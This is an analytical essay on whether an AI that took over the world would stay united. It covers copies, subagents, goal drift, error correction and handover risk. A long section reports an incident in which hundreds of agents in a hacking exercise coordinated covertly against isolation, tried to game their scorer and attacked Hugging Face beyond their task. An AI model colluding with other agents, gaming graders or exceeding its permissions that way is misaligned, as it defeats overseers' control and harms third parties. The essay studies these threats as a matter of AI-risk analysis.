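# Whether a Victorious AI Would Stay United: Copies, Subagents and the Risk of Internal Division

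## What a victorious AI order is, and what would count as its breaking up

Many accounts of the danger from artificial intelligence end in a takeover, in which one AI system, or a bloc of systems working together, defeats human governments and every rival AI, and governs from then on. The winner would run in many data centres and act through millions of programs, some of them copies of itself and others specialists in particular jobs. Through them it would operate the factories, power stations and weapons on which its rule depends. Human conquerors who ruled through many subordinates often faced governors and generals who stopped obeying. Would an AI conqueror face the same trouble, and if not, what would keep its parts on one side?

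If a victorious AI stays united, the war it won could be the last one, and its goals could shape the future for as long as it lasts. If it splits, its factions could fight another war, with whatever weapons it had built since its victory. Any humans who survived the takeover would have to live through that war too. They could not count on the split to rescue them, since a quarrel between two AI factions gives neither side a reason to care about people.

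### Why "singleton" assumes the answer

A unified world power is usually called a "singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could all qualify. Bostrom also counts a world whose societies have all converged on the same values, so the "agency" need not be an office or a ruler.

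By definition, a singleton has the power to prevent internal threats, so a world power that breaks up from within either never was a singleton or has ceased to be one. Calling the AI a singleton on the day it wins therefore assumes that it will hold together. Its victory is evidence of strength against outsiders, which is different from control over its own parts. Bostrom writes only that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", and he makes this depend on surveillance, mind control and other security technologies good enough to stop internal challengers from emerging. It is safer to speak of a victor, or an AI order, and to ask whether it becomes a singleton and remains one.

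### The parts of the order

Saying that an AI system "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving that thing. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, uses "goal" in this sense. The argument doesn't depend on whether the system feels anything.

A *copy* is a running AI system that started from the same weights as another, or from the same saved state. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine a model's behaviour. One model running in a data centre in Oregon and again in Virginia makes two copies. Richard Ngo argues in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that whoever has one generally intelligent system has strong incentives to run many copies of it, because more copies do more work, and to connect them so that they can share what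 they learn. He also expects that different copies may have different goals, which would make the collective less single-minded than one equally intelligent system.

A *subagent* is an AI system that does part of a task for another AI system, whether or not the two are copies. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant in 2030 that is asked to speed up the home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself and sends a cluster of small, cheap models of another make to probe the router. All of them are subagents, but only the seventeen copies started with the assistant's weights.

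A *successor* is a newly designed or retrained system to which an older one hands over its work or power, as when the victor builds a better strategist and puts it in charge of defence. The handover is hard to undo because, as Salib points out, a successor that has different goals from the original would want to keep them rather than revert to the original.

*Goal drift* is a change in what a system pursues that its earlier self would not have endorsed. The blog post *ai might surprise itself by going rogue* compares it to the midlife crisis of someone who has been too busy for years to ask whether they want the life they have, then gets a few weeks alone and leaves their job and marriage. An AI system may likewise think for longer in deployment than it did in testing. The post adds that a system that had such an insight could pass it on to many or most of its copies at once. Drift is therefore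 different from division, because if every copy changes in the same way, the order has new aims but is as united as before.

An *indexical goal* is a goal that refers to its holder. Two copies that both want as many factories as possible want the same thing, but two copies that each want "my survival" want different things, and they become rivals when there is only enough power to run one of them, even if they are identical. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are happy whenever either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one agent.

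With AI systems, it is also unclear what "my" refers to. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists several candidates, including the weights, a persona, a single conversation and the whole collection of running instances. A system that identifies with the collection might sacrifice individual instances to preserve it. Copies that all pursue "my survival" could therefore conflict or cooperate, depending on what each identifies with. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different scale of identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

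### What does not count as breaking up

*Fragmentation* is the division of one AI order into two or more factions that no common authority can overrule. A faction is a group of parts that has its own aims and the means to pursue them against the centre (the part that sets goals and settles disputes) or against other parts. Many things can go wrong in an AI order without fragmentation.

If a subagent misreads a sensor and blacks out a region, the damage may be enormous, but there is no adversary. Finnveden and colleagues make this distinction when they define an aligned system as one that pursues the goals of the institution it serves. Such a system can still act badly, but only by mistake, and it never chooses an action because that action would destabilise the institution.

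The parts of a united order can also disagree honestly about means. Two parts may share a goal but have different evidence on whether reactors or solar panels serve it better. If the centre chooses reactors and the part that favoured solar complies, the order has worked as it should. The dispute becomes fragmentation when the losing side refuses to comply and nobody can make it.

Planned decentralization is the easiest case to misjudge, because from outside it can look exactly like a break-up. Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic": it could contain many different independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might increase its internal diversity on purpose if that helped it. The order remains united as long as the centre can take back the power it delegated. For example, a province that runs its own economy under a charter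 the centre can revoke is still part of a united order. If that province has enough weapons to defy a revocation and is willing to use them, the order has fragmented, even if no fighting has started.

### The four steps to a war inside the order

For a victorious AI order to break up and fight itself, four things have to happen:

1. Some parts come to want different things from the centre or from one another.
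2. Those parts hold independent means: computing power, energy, weapons, or the ability to make more copies of themselves.
3. Nobody finds the difference and corrects it in time, that is, before the parts can resist correction.
4. Conflict looks better to the parts than a settlement.

A copy that schedules maintenance endangers no one, however far it drifts, if the centre can cut its power. A copy that runs a missile plant with its own reactor could be dangerous if it drifted, because it has access to weapons and the centre cannot cut its power. A similar distinction applies to human coups and revolutions. Finnveden and colleagues divide the successful ones into those that essential supporters of the state, such as the army, launched or let happen, and those that succeeded against the supporters' consistent opposition. In an order where AI systems do all the essential work, a drifted subagent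 with real means would be like the army, able to launch a revolt or let one happen.

Even parts that have different aims, hold weapons and have escaped detection may find that they would lose more from a war than they could gain. They might then accept a new common authority, or agree on a border and separate, which would be fragmentation without war.

A war needs all four steps, so a defender of unity has to show only that one of them will reliably fail for as long as the order is supposed to last. If the chance of a break is one in 10,000 each year, the order has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 100,000. For a better than even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk must stay below roughly one in 1.4 million. These figures assume a constant risk, but the risk could change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution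 could first secure a few decades of stability and use that time to work on stability for the next few centuries.

Multiplying four small probabilities together as if they were independent would also be a mistake. Whatever changes a subagent's goals may also change those of the systems that check it, since the checkers may have to study the same information. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem and answer that a few unaffected testers would be enough to warn of the change.

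### Two opposite answers

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, argues in *God Hates Singletons* (2023) that no such order can last and that "taking over the world is fatal." He thinks any large power must act through sub-agencies, which become factions with their own interests, and that without external enemies nothing forces them to cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think AI at roughly human level would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They also think such an institution could, more likely than not, remove any internal source of drift it wanted to.

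The two positions are closer than they sound. Tivy grants that if someone designed an agent that kept its goals and reliably cooperated with its own copies and subagents, the result would probably be a singleton, but he denies that such a design exists. Part of his evidence is that researchers gave up after some twenty years of looking for a mathematical proof of such stability. He connects their failure to theorems, including Gödel's, on what a formal system can prove about itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the theorems limit what a system can prove, and the parts of an order can stay loyal without a proof that they will. Finnveden and colleagues claim only a high probability of stability. Tivy also gives no dates, so an order that broke up after 50,000 years would still prove him right, though people alive at its founding could not tell it from a permanent one.

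*AGI and Lock-in* has a narrower scope than its conclusion suggests, because it covers what is feasible and says little about what is likely. It presents the case for error-free storage of goals and defence against outsiders as solid. It is more tentative about alignment and drift, where it acknowledges having no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of change. Its most confident claim is about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, partly because such a civilization could stop changing.

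Above all, Finnveden and colleagues assume that someone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of their argument for internal stability depends on this assumption. Their scenario has no threat of a coup from within, because aligned AI systems have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have joined one. They assume a solution only to an easy version of the problem, in which the systems need not be smarter than humans or compete with unaligned rivals, and their goals need only be close to the intended ones. If humanity fails to solve even that version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, and they explicitly choose not to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible in that case.

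In most accounts of an AI takeover, the victor is misaligned. It took power because its goals were not the ones its makers intended. A misaligned victor could still be united, since a million copies could share a goal that no human would endorse. But it now has the same problem its makers had, which is getting other AI systems to pursue its goals. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that, without a major breakthrough in alignment, any entity, human or AI, that builds an AI more capable than itself risks creating a powerful competitor.

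The AI's task is easier than the human one in some respects. It only has to pass on its own values, not specify human ones. It can copy itself, whereas its makers had to train something new, and it can decline to build anything smarter. It can also use slow and wasteful methods of checking because it has no rivals left. But its own existence is evidence that the problem was hard. It may have won before solving the problem, with millions of subordinates already in place. And if its goals are spread through its habits of thought, as Finnveden and colleagues suspect human values are, it may have no clear statement of them to pass on.

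The victor would also lack competition, which limits bad governance among ordinary organisations. Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AI systems. They expect the managing AIs to test every new subagent but occasionally give broad powers to one that does not share their goals. They also expect competition to address this problem, because badly governed companies waste their resources and fail while better ones survive. A power that has eliminated all its competitors has no better-governed rival to replace it when it makes the same mistake.

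## How identical copies of an AI come to differ

Unlike any two human governors, two copies of an AI that start from the same weights are identical at first, so something has to make them different before they can disagree about aims. A disk failure or a faulty transfer can change some of the stored numbers. Copies can also grow apart when every number is correct and every program runs as designed, because they encounter different things and learn different lessons from them. Engineers know how to almost eliminate accidental changes, but their methods don't prevent the differences that come from learning.

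### Errors in storing and copying

Suppose the victor keeps its weights in three separate stores, and each bit in each store has a one-in-a-million chance (p = 10⁻⁶) of flipping within a year. At the end of the year, a program compares the stores bit by bit, takes the majority value and corrects any copy that differs. The vote on a bit goes wrong only if at least two of its three copies have flipped, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹².

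Even this is not quite enough for a large model, because it has so many bits. One with a trillion 16-bit weights would still pick up about 48 wrong bits a year. With seven stores, four copies of a bit would have to flip together to cause an error, and the same model would pick up one wrong bit in nearly two billion years. Other methods need less storage. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the noisy-channel theorem from information theory. Under certain assumptions, a good code can make the chance of error in a long message as small as one likes while lengthening the message only by a constant factor.

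Errors can also occur while a program runs, and one wrong intermediate result can corrupt every later one. The simplest remedy is to break the calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common output. Adding machines cuts the error rate exponentially, so the number of machines per part has to grow only with the logarithm of the calculation's length. A calculation of w steps then takes computing work proportional to w log w instead of w. Lengthening a calculation from 10¹² steps to 10²⁴ only about doubles the number of machines needed for each part.

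All this assumes that the system uses discrete numbers, as almost all AI systems do today, and that errors strike independently. Independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but fails for larger events. One earthquake could destroy three stores in the same building, and a bug in the copying program could corrupt every store in the same way. Keeping the stores far apart protects them from a single earthquake, and testing should catch most bugs before they spread. *AGI and Lock-in* identifies the remaining threats as a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action. Deliberate action from inside would require a part of the order that already wanted something different, so storage errors are unlikely to be how a division begins.

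### Learning without any error

Suppose one copy spends ten years running a power grid in Oregon while another spends ten years hunting for human resistance groups in Virginia. Both have to learn facts and adjust their habits of judgment to do their jobs. By the end they would differ in many ways, and a majority vote among copies would not correct the differences, because neither copy is a damaged version of the other.

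How much it matters that copies learn different things depends on where they store what they learn. If they keep their weights fixed and write what they learn into notes, as most deployed language models do now, each copy can read the others' notes. If learning changes the weights, what a copy learns gets mixed up with everything else in its network, perhaps including its goals.

*AGI and Lock-in* lists several things that change human values: ageing, social pressure, bodily conditions such as hunger, and new information or arguments. Evolution probably gave people these responses because they helped our ancestors. Designers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could reduce or remove them. New information is the hardest to do without, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning about it. Two copies that hear the same arguments in a different order may reach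 different conclusions, even if neither has made an identifiable mistake.

Copies with the same goal can also come to differ when their concepts change. Suppose two copies both want as many factories as possible. One works with microscopic machines that build more of themselves, and comes to count each machine as a factory. The other runs steelworks and doesn't. Their goal is still worded the same way, but the first copy would now melt down the steelworks to make a billion tiny machines, and the second would try to prevent it. *AGI and Lock-in* relates this problem to what de Blanc (2011) called ontological crises, in which a system's picture of the world changes and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. The problem seems especially hard to handle because most goals have to refer to other concepts that the system has learned.

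Indexical goals, such as "my survival", set copies apart from the moment of copying, before the copies learn anything different. *AGI and Lock-in* gives this as one drawback of building AI from scans of human brains, since each copy would pursue its own happiness and the copies could end up in conflict. Error correction would not prevent this, because it would only preserve the indexical goal in every copy.

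### Whether a goal can have a place of its own

Much of this trouble would go away if a system stored its goal separately from its knowledge. The writer Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, doubts that advanced AI will work this way. He grants that a unified agent may be able to preserve its goal if it has a crisply specified utility function (a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is). But he thinks AI could just as plausibly be a "society" of interacting parts, each pursuing its own ends, with no utility function for the whole. Ecosystems and economies are like this, and so are human brains, where competing impulses gain and lose strength over time. The "goals" of such a society emerge from the interactions among its parts, so they change whenever the mix of parts changes, and there is no single goal to lock in.

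Tomasik adds two reasons why an AI's values might drift faster than people's do. Human brains change slowly, which helps explain why some values appear in every culture, whereas anyone with access can rewrite a computer's goals overnight. An AI system that improves itself also has to get every change right. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that a system that doesn't prove its changes correct is sure to go wrong somewhere in a billion of them. Yudkowsky's argument holds unless each change is extremely safe. Even if each change has only a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goal, a billion independent changes have a 63 percent chance of corrupting it at least once.

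Tomasik also gives reasons why an AI might keep its goal. An agent has a strong incentive to protect its goal, because a future self with a different goal would work against it. Humans have had the same incentive and failed, but unlike an AI, they can't copy themselves exactly or return to an earlier state of mind. Stability may also be easier to keep than to reach, which he compares to a golf ball that rolls for a long time, drops into a hole and stays there. A central power might even force one goal on every agent and use programs to watch for rebellion. On balance, he still leans towards thinking goal preservation is "pretty hard".

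Part of his argument is that values have always changed, so anyone who claims that this time is different has the burden of proof. This history is a good reason to doubt that present human values will last, but a weaker reason to expect a victorious AI to drift, because none of the creatures whose values drifted in the past could store a goal digitally and compare their current goal with the original. He is also describing the drift of a whole civilization, which stays united if all its parts change together. His argument is therefore relevant to division mainly where the parts have different jobs and change at different rates.

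The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks it may instead be possible to build AI systems whose values are stored in small, modular, redundant parts, insulated from changes elsewhere in the system. Each copy could then compare its stored values with the centre's, and the victor could repair any difference as it would any other storage error. Hanson still expects competition to cause drift, because some values help their holders gain influence over others. A victor without rivals would face less of this pressure, though its own departments might still compete for computing power.

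Storing an AI's goal in a file would make it much easier to keep the goals of its copies the same, but would not guarantee it. The file has to state the goal using concepts such as "factory", and if the rest of the system determines what counts as a factory, two copies with the same file can still pursue different goals. The file also has to control what the system does. A copy could have a perfect record of the goal and still act on habits learned in other parts of its network.

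### What narrow training does to a model

Nobody has found a separate file that holds a present language model's goals, and there is some evidence that these models' skills and values are entangled. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained further on the narrow task of writing insecure code without warning the user then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

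The effect is uneven, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to see whether a model could learn it equally well while behaving better in general, but found no strong example. They also compared the network's internal activity before and after the narrow training. It had shifted in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. One would not expect narrow training to have such broad effects if goals sat in an insulated module.

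Another of their results is more reassuring for an order made of copies. The network's activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so the change is at least partly predictable. Two copies that start from the same state and take the same extra training would probably change in much the same way, and a centre might be able to forecast the result. The danger comes from giving copies different training, as specialization does. It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary work, because insecure code is a bad example to learn from, and ten years of running a power grid might have no such effect.

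### Random scatter and systematic difference

Copies can behave differently even when their weights and their tasks are the same, because language models choose their words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this scatter. They gave the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

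error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the inconsistent part. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Question difficulty did not fully explain this. When they split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, errors in the longer half were clearly more random, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent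 on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample.

Such random errors could do a lot of damage in power stations run by a victorious AI. But they are a poor basis for a faction, which needs a lasting difference that many copies share. If each copy errs in a different way, none has allies. Random differences are also easy to average out. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. A bias that all copies share would therefore survive averaging, but it wouldn't set them against one another.

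Random variation in the copies' choices could still start a lasting difference. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that actions in the world often can't be undone. Suppose two identical copies face the same dispute in two provinces, and by chance one compromises and the other uses force. They then face different consequences and learn from them, so the random choice leads to a difference in experience that averaging their answers won't remove.

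Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would make unity more likely, or at least organized revolt less likely. However, they could measure systematic error only where the right answer was known, which is not the case for a hidden goal. They also expect systematic error to dominate when the training objective itself is badly chosen, which is how many accounts of an AI takeover begin.

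### Do agents side with their weights or with their situation?

The forum essay *AI identity is not tied to its model* argues that current agents identify more with their context, meaning their memories and assigned role, than with their weights. If copies instead thought of themselves as one being wherever they ran, different experience might not divide them. The essay's evidence comes from Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages. An agent called Pith moved from one company's model to another's and described it as "waking up in a different body", as though its memories made it Pith. Another agent devoted nearly all its activity to spreading the hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad. The essay concludes that the future looks more like an "AI civilisation" than a singleton, and that a sudden takeover by one coordinated population of agents is less likely.

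A commenter on the essay disagrees almost completely. He argues that models go along with whatever they think the user wants, so context changes which actions are useful but doesn't change the models' values. An agent surrounded by talk of hadith, for example, will talk about hadith. He also tested a case where the two explanations predict different behavior. He placed a Claude Opus model in a long conversation full of antisemitic claims, partly written by another model, and asked it to help design an AI that would kill off supposedly undesirable races. If identity came from context, the model should have continued in the same spirit, but it refused.

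That is one anecdote against others, and neither side ran a controlled experiment. Pith's remark is also weak evidence about identity, since a model with a diary in its context will tend to continue it. The refusal is more informative because the model acted against its context. It shows that training can set limits that context doesn't easily change, though the commenter admits that long conversations sometimes weaken them.

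However, copies may not need different values to end up opposed. The essay replies to the commenter that Claude will support any religion and fit into any culture, depending on context, and that this is enough to push different copies into zero-sum conflicts. Copies with the same disposition to serve whoever is in front of them would be united or divided depending on whether they served the same master. In *The Artificial Self*, too, a model's behaviour depended heavily on which scale of identity its instructions described, so a victor might be able to choose how its copies think of themselves.

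### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, written by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most were copies of each other.

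The agents soon took on different roles. The one that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. It became a leader because of when it arrived and the budget it had, not because of anything in its weights.

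The agents were less divided than the figure of 700 participants out of 1,200 suggests. METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it, so at most 53 or so stayed out. Most of the other non-participants were probably not active on the board during the attack. A small fraction of agents kept to their own tasks. METR describes one that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious. Another took part but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, citing the ethical risk. In a third case, an agent asked the board for consent before emailing a researcher to get access to data, and the agents dropped the idea on ethical grounds.

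Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined mainly because they had a problem in common. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents wanted to trick the program that scored them. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

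| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning favours | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, the agents joined more out of common interest than fellow feeling. The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Copies that reason alike can make the same mistake, and in this case the mistake kept them united because it gave hundreds of them the same imaginary obstacle to overcome.

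Some agents went further and gave up their own chances of success for the group. Several projects needed volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its task. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent weighed its reluctance against "continuity and fairness" and appears to have gone ahead. Social pressure seems to have worked on it, though AI designers might hope that AIs wouldn't be susceptible to it.

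These sacrifices were smaller than they look. The volunteers often had little budget left, or believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer they should not have seen. The agent that invented one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own minutes before submitting its work, because it thought the experiment put its task at too much risk. So the agents did have something like an indexical goal, "pass my task", but it usually didn't conflict with helping the others, since a trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would have worked for all of them.

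The agents still had conflicts. They developed rules for holding, vetoing and owning pieces of work, but didn't always follow them. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten shared files despite its request to wait, and suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. The agents didn't trust each other just because they were copies, and they responded by building institutions rather than splitting into factions.

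The investigation had limits that affect these conclusions. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the main model, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so they provide little evidence about the many thousands that never did. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Their solidarity may come more from that training than from being copies.

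With those cautions, the case is good evidence that copies with different tasks can find one another and organize within hours without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that they would stay together for long, or cooperate when only one could win. METR studied about five days of activity on the board, and no agent had to lose for another to succeed.

The same solidarity could threaten a victorious AI, because copies that side with each other so readily could also side with each other against a centre. A drifted copy would then not have to persuade the others one at a time. OpenAI was in the position that the centre of an AI order would occupy. It had set the task and the rules, and more than nine in ten of the agents established on the board joined an attack that broke those rules. Copies might treat a centre that was itself a copy as a peer, which they did not do with OpenAI. But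 OpenAI had the advantage of owning the computers. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Agents that ran on their own power supply would have been harder to stop.

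## How goals change when work is delegated to subagents and successors

A victorious AI that needs a system to run a new power station can start another copy of itself, instruct a different existing system, or train a new one. Each option passes on a goal along with the work, and part of that goal can be lost in the transfer.

### Copying, instructing and building

Delegating to an exact copy changes the goal least. The copy starts from the same weights, so it has whatever goal those weights produce, even if nobody can put that goal into words. But the weights don't include the original's recent memory, so the copy won't know why the original wanted a particular power station unless it gets the original's notes or saved state. A goal such as "my survival" would also refer to the copy instead of the original, and later experience can make the copies' goals diverge. Using full copies wastes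 computing power on simple jobs such as running a pump, which don't need a system capable of planning a war.

A subagent's verbal instructions leave out whatever the instructing system took for granted, such as exceptions and the reason for the task. Suppose the victor wants as many factories as possible and tells a subagent to keep Oregon supplied with electricity. If the victor later wants to cut Oregon's power to build factories in Virginia, a subagent that treats reliable power as an end in itself will resist. AI researchers use the term *intrinsification* for a system's adoption of a means as a permanent end. The subagent also has dispositions from its own training, which an instruction doesn't erase.

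The builder of a successor has to create its goal through training or design, then test whether that worked. Tests only approximate what the builder wants. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a mathematical study of the limits of self-improvement, includes a result in which a system's true performance falls because of the gap between an approximate measure and the real objective, even though the system's goals never change. A victor that chose each new strategist by its results in war games might find that its strategists got worse at fighting real wars as their war-game results improved.

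### The arithmetic of repeated handovers

Suppose a centre directs a billion subagents through layers of supervisors, each with ten systems under it. The goal then passes through nine handovers, because 10⁹ is a billion. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of preserving the goal, and a lost goal never comes back, about 63 percent of the subagents at the bottom will still have the original goal (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). With a thousand systems under each supervisor, there are three handovers, and about 86 percent will still have it.

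The flatter hierarchy is better only if a supervisor can instruct a thousand systems almost as carefully as ten. If its chance of preserving the goal fell below about 86 percent per handover, it would do worse than the tall one.

The risk to unity also depends on where in the hierarchy the goal gets lost. A failure at the bottom affects one subagent, but a failure in one of the ten supervisors directly under the centre gives 100 million subagents the same wrong goal. Those subagents could become a faction with a common aim and a chain of command already in place. With these numbers, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten supervisors fails.

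AI systems can avoid some of this because the centre can send the same text of the goal to all billion subagents, rather than have it passed from one to the next. A subagent that services pumps still gets its daily orders from a supervisor, which may have misunderstood what the pumps are for. But the subagent can check those orders against the original text and notice when they make no sense.

Even a modest ability to notice and repair errors changes the result. Suppose each handover still has a 5 percent chance of losing the goal, but also has a 20 percent chance of restoring it if an earlier handover lost it. As more levels are added, the share of subagents with the right goal then settles at 80 percent.

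Passing a goal through successive generations is more dangerous than passing it down levels of command, because there can be many more generations. If each successor has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping its predecessor's goal, the goal has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand generations (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A lost goal is also less likely to be restored, because the successor that lost it now holds the power and has no wish to get it back. But the order would divide only if some parts followed the successor and others kept the old goal.

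### When a goal could last for ever

Any fixed risk per handover, however small, will destroy the goal eventually. A falling risk may not. Let pₙ be the chance that the nth handover fails if all the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that the goal survives every handover is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

As long as no single handover is certain to fail, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The risks must therefore shrink, and shrink fast enough:

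| Chance of failure at successive handovers | Survives 10 | Survives 1,000 | Survives all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 every time | 99% | 37% | 0% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/10,000, 1/10,201, 1/10,404, … | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99% |

With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival is 3/4 after one handover, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three. It keeps falling but never goes below 1/2. The last row uses the same series but starts at 1/100².

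Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. An order with only its own record to go on would estimate risks like these. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees n successes in a row should put the chance that the next attempt fails at 1/(n + 2). The order would grow more confident about its next handover with each success, but would still put its chance of surviving all of them at zero. To justify a higher estimate, it needs some reason to think that its methods are improving or were sound from the start.

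This explains the strengths and limits of Yudkowsky's argument that an AI making a billion changes without proving them correct will get at least one wrong. In the passage Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky assumes a "conditionally independent failure probability each time", as in the first row of the table. Proofs would help because they all rest on the same axioms and checking program, so the AI takes one large risk instead of a billion small ones. If the axioms and program are sound, all billion changes are safe in the respects the proofs cover, but a flaw in either could undermine all the proofs at once.

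An institution could also keep the total risk finite without proof, by using each stable period to make the next one safer, as Finnveden and colleagues propose in *AGI and Lock-in*. If the risk were 1 percent in the first period and halved in every period after that, the total would be 2 percent, and the institution would have about a 98 percent chance of lasting for ever. Yudkowsky's "guaranteed" failure therefore doesn't follow for an institution that keeps getting safer. But nobody has shown that the risk would fall that fast, and further study might not reduce the risk from some causes of failure at all.

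A victorious AI could also hand over to successors less often. If each handover has a 1 in 1,000 risk of changing the goal, the goal has about a 99 percent chance of staying the same through ten handovers.

### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

The best-known attempt to work out how an AI could trust its successors by proof is by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version of the model ran into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The problem goes like this:

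1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T.
3. It can't list everything the successor will do, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
4. That would be a proof in T that T's own proofs about safety are reliable. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", T also proves P itself. The agent could then prove that *any* action is safe, including the most dangerous one.

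This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*. A consistent agent of this kind can't approve a successor that reasons with the full strength of T. It could approve one that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that system reliable. That successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the last.

The third step matters because a successor is usually meant to be smarter than its builder. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write in the abstract accompanying its *New report* (2015) that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor more abstractly, which they call *Vingean reflection*.

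A victorious AI would have to judge a successor by how it thinks, and people already judge machines in a similar way. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win. They also knew exactly what counted as winning, whereas a victorious AI might not have such a clear definition of its own goal.

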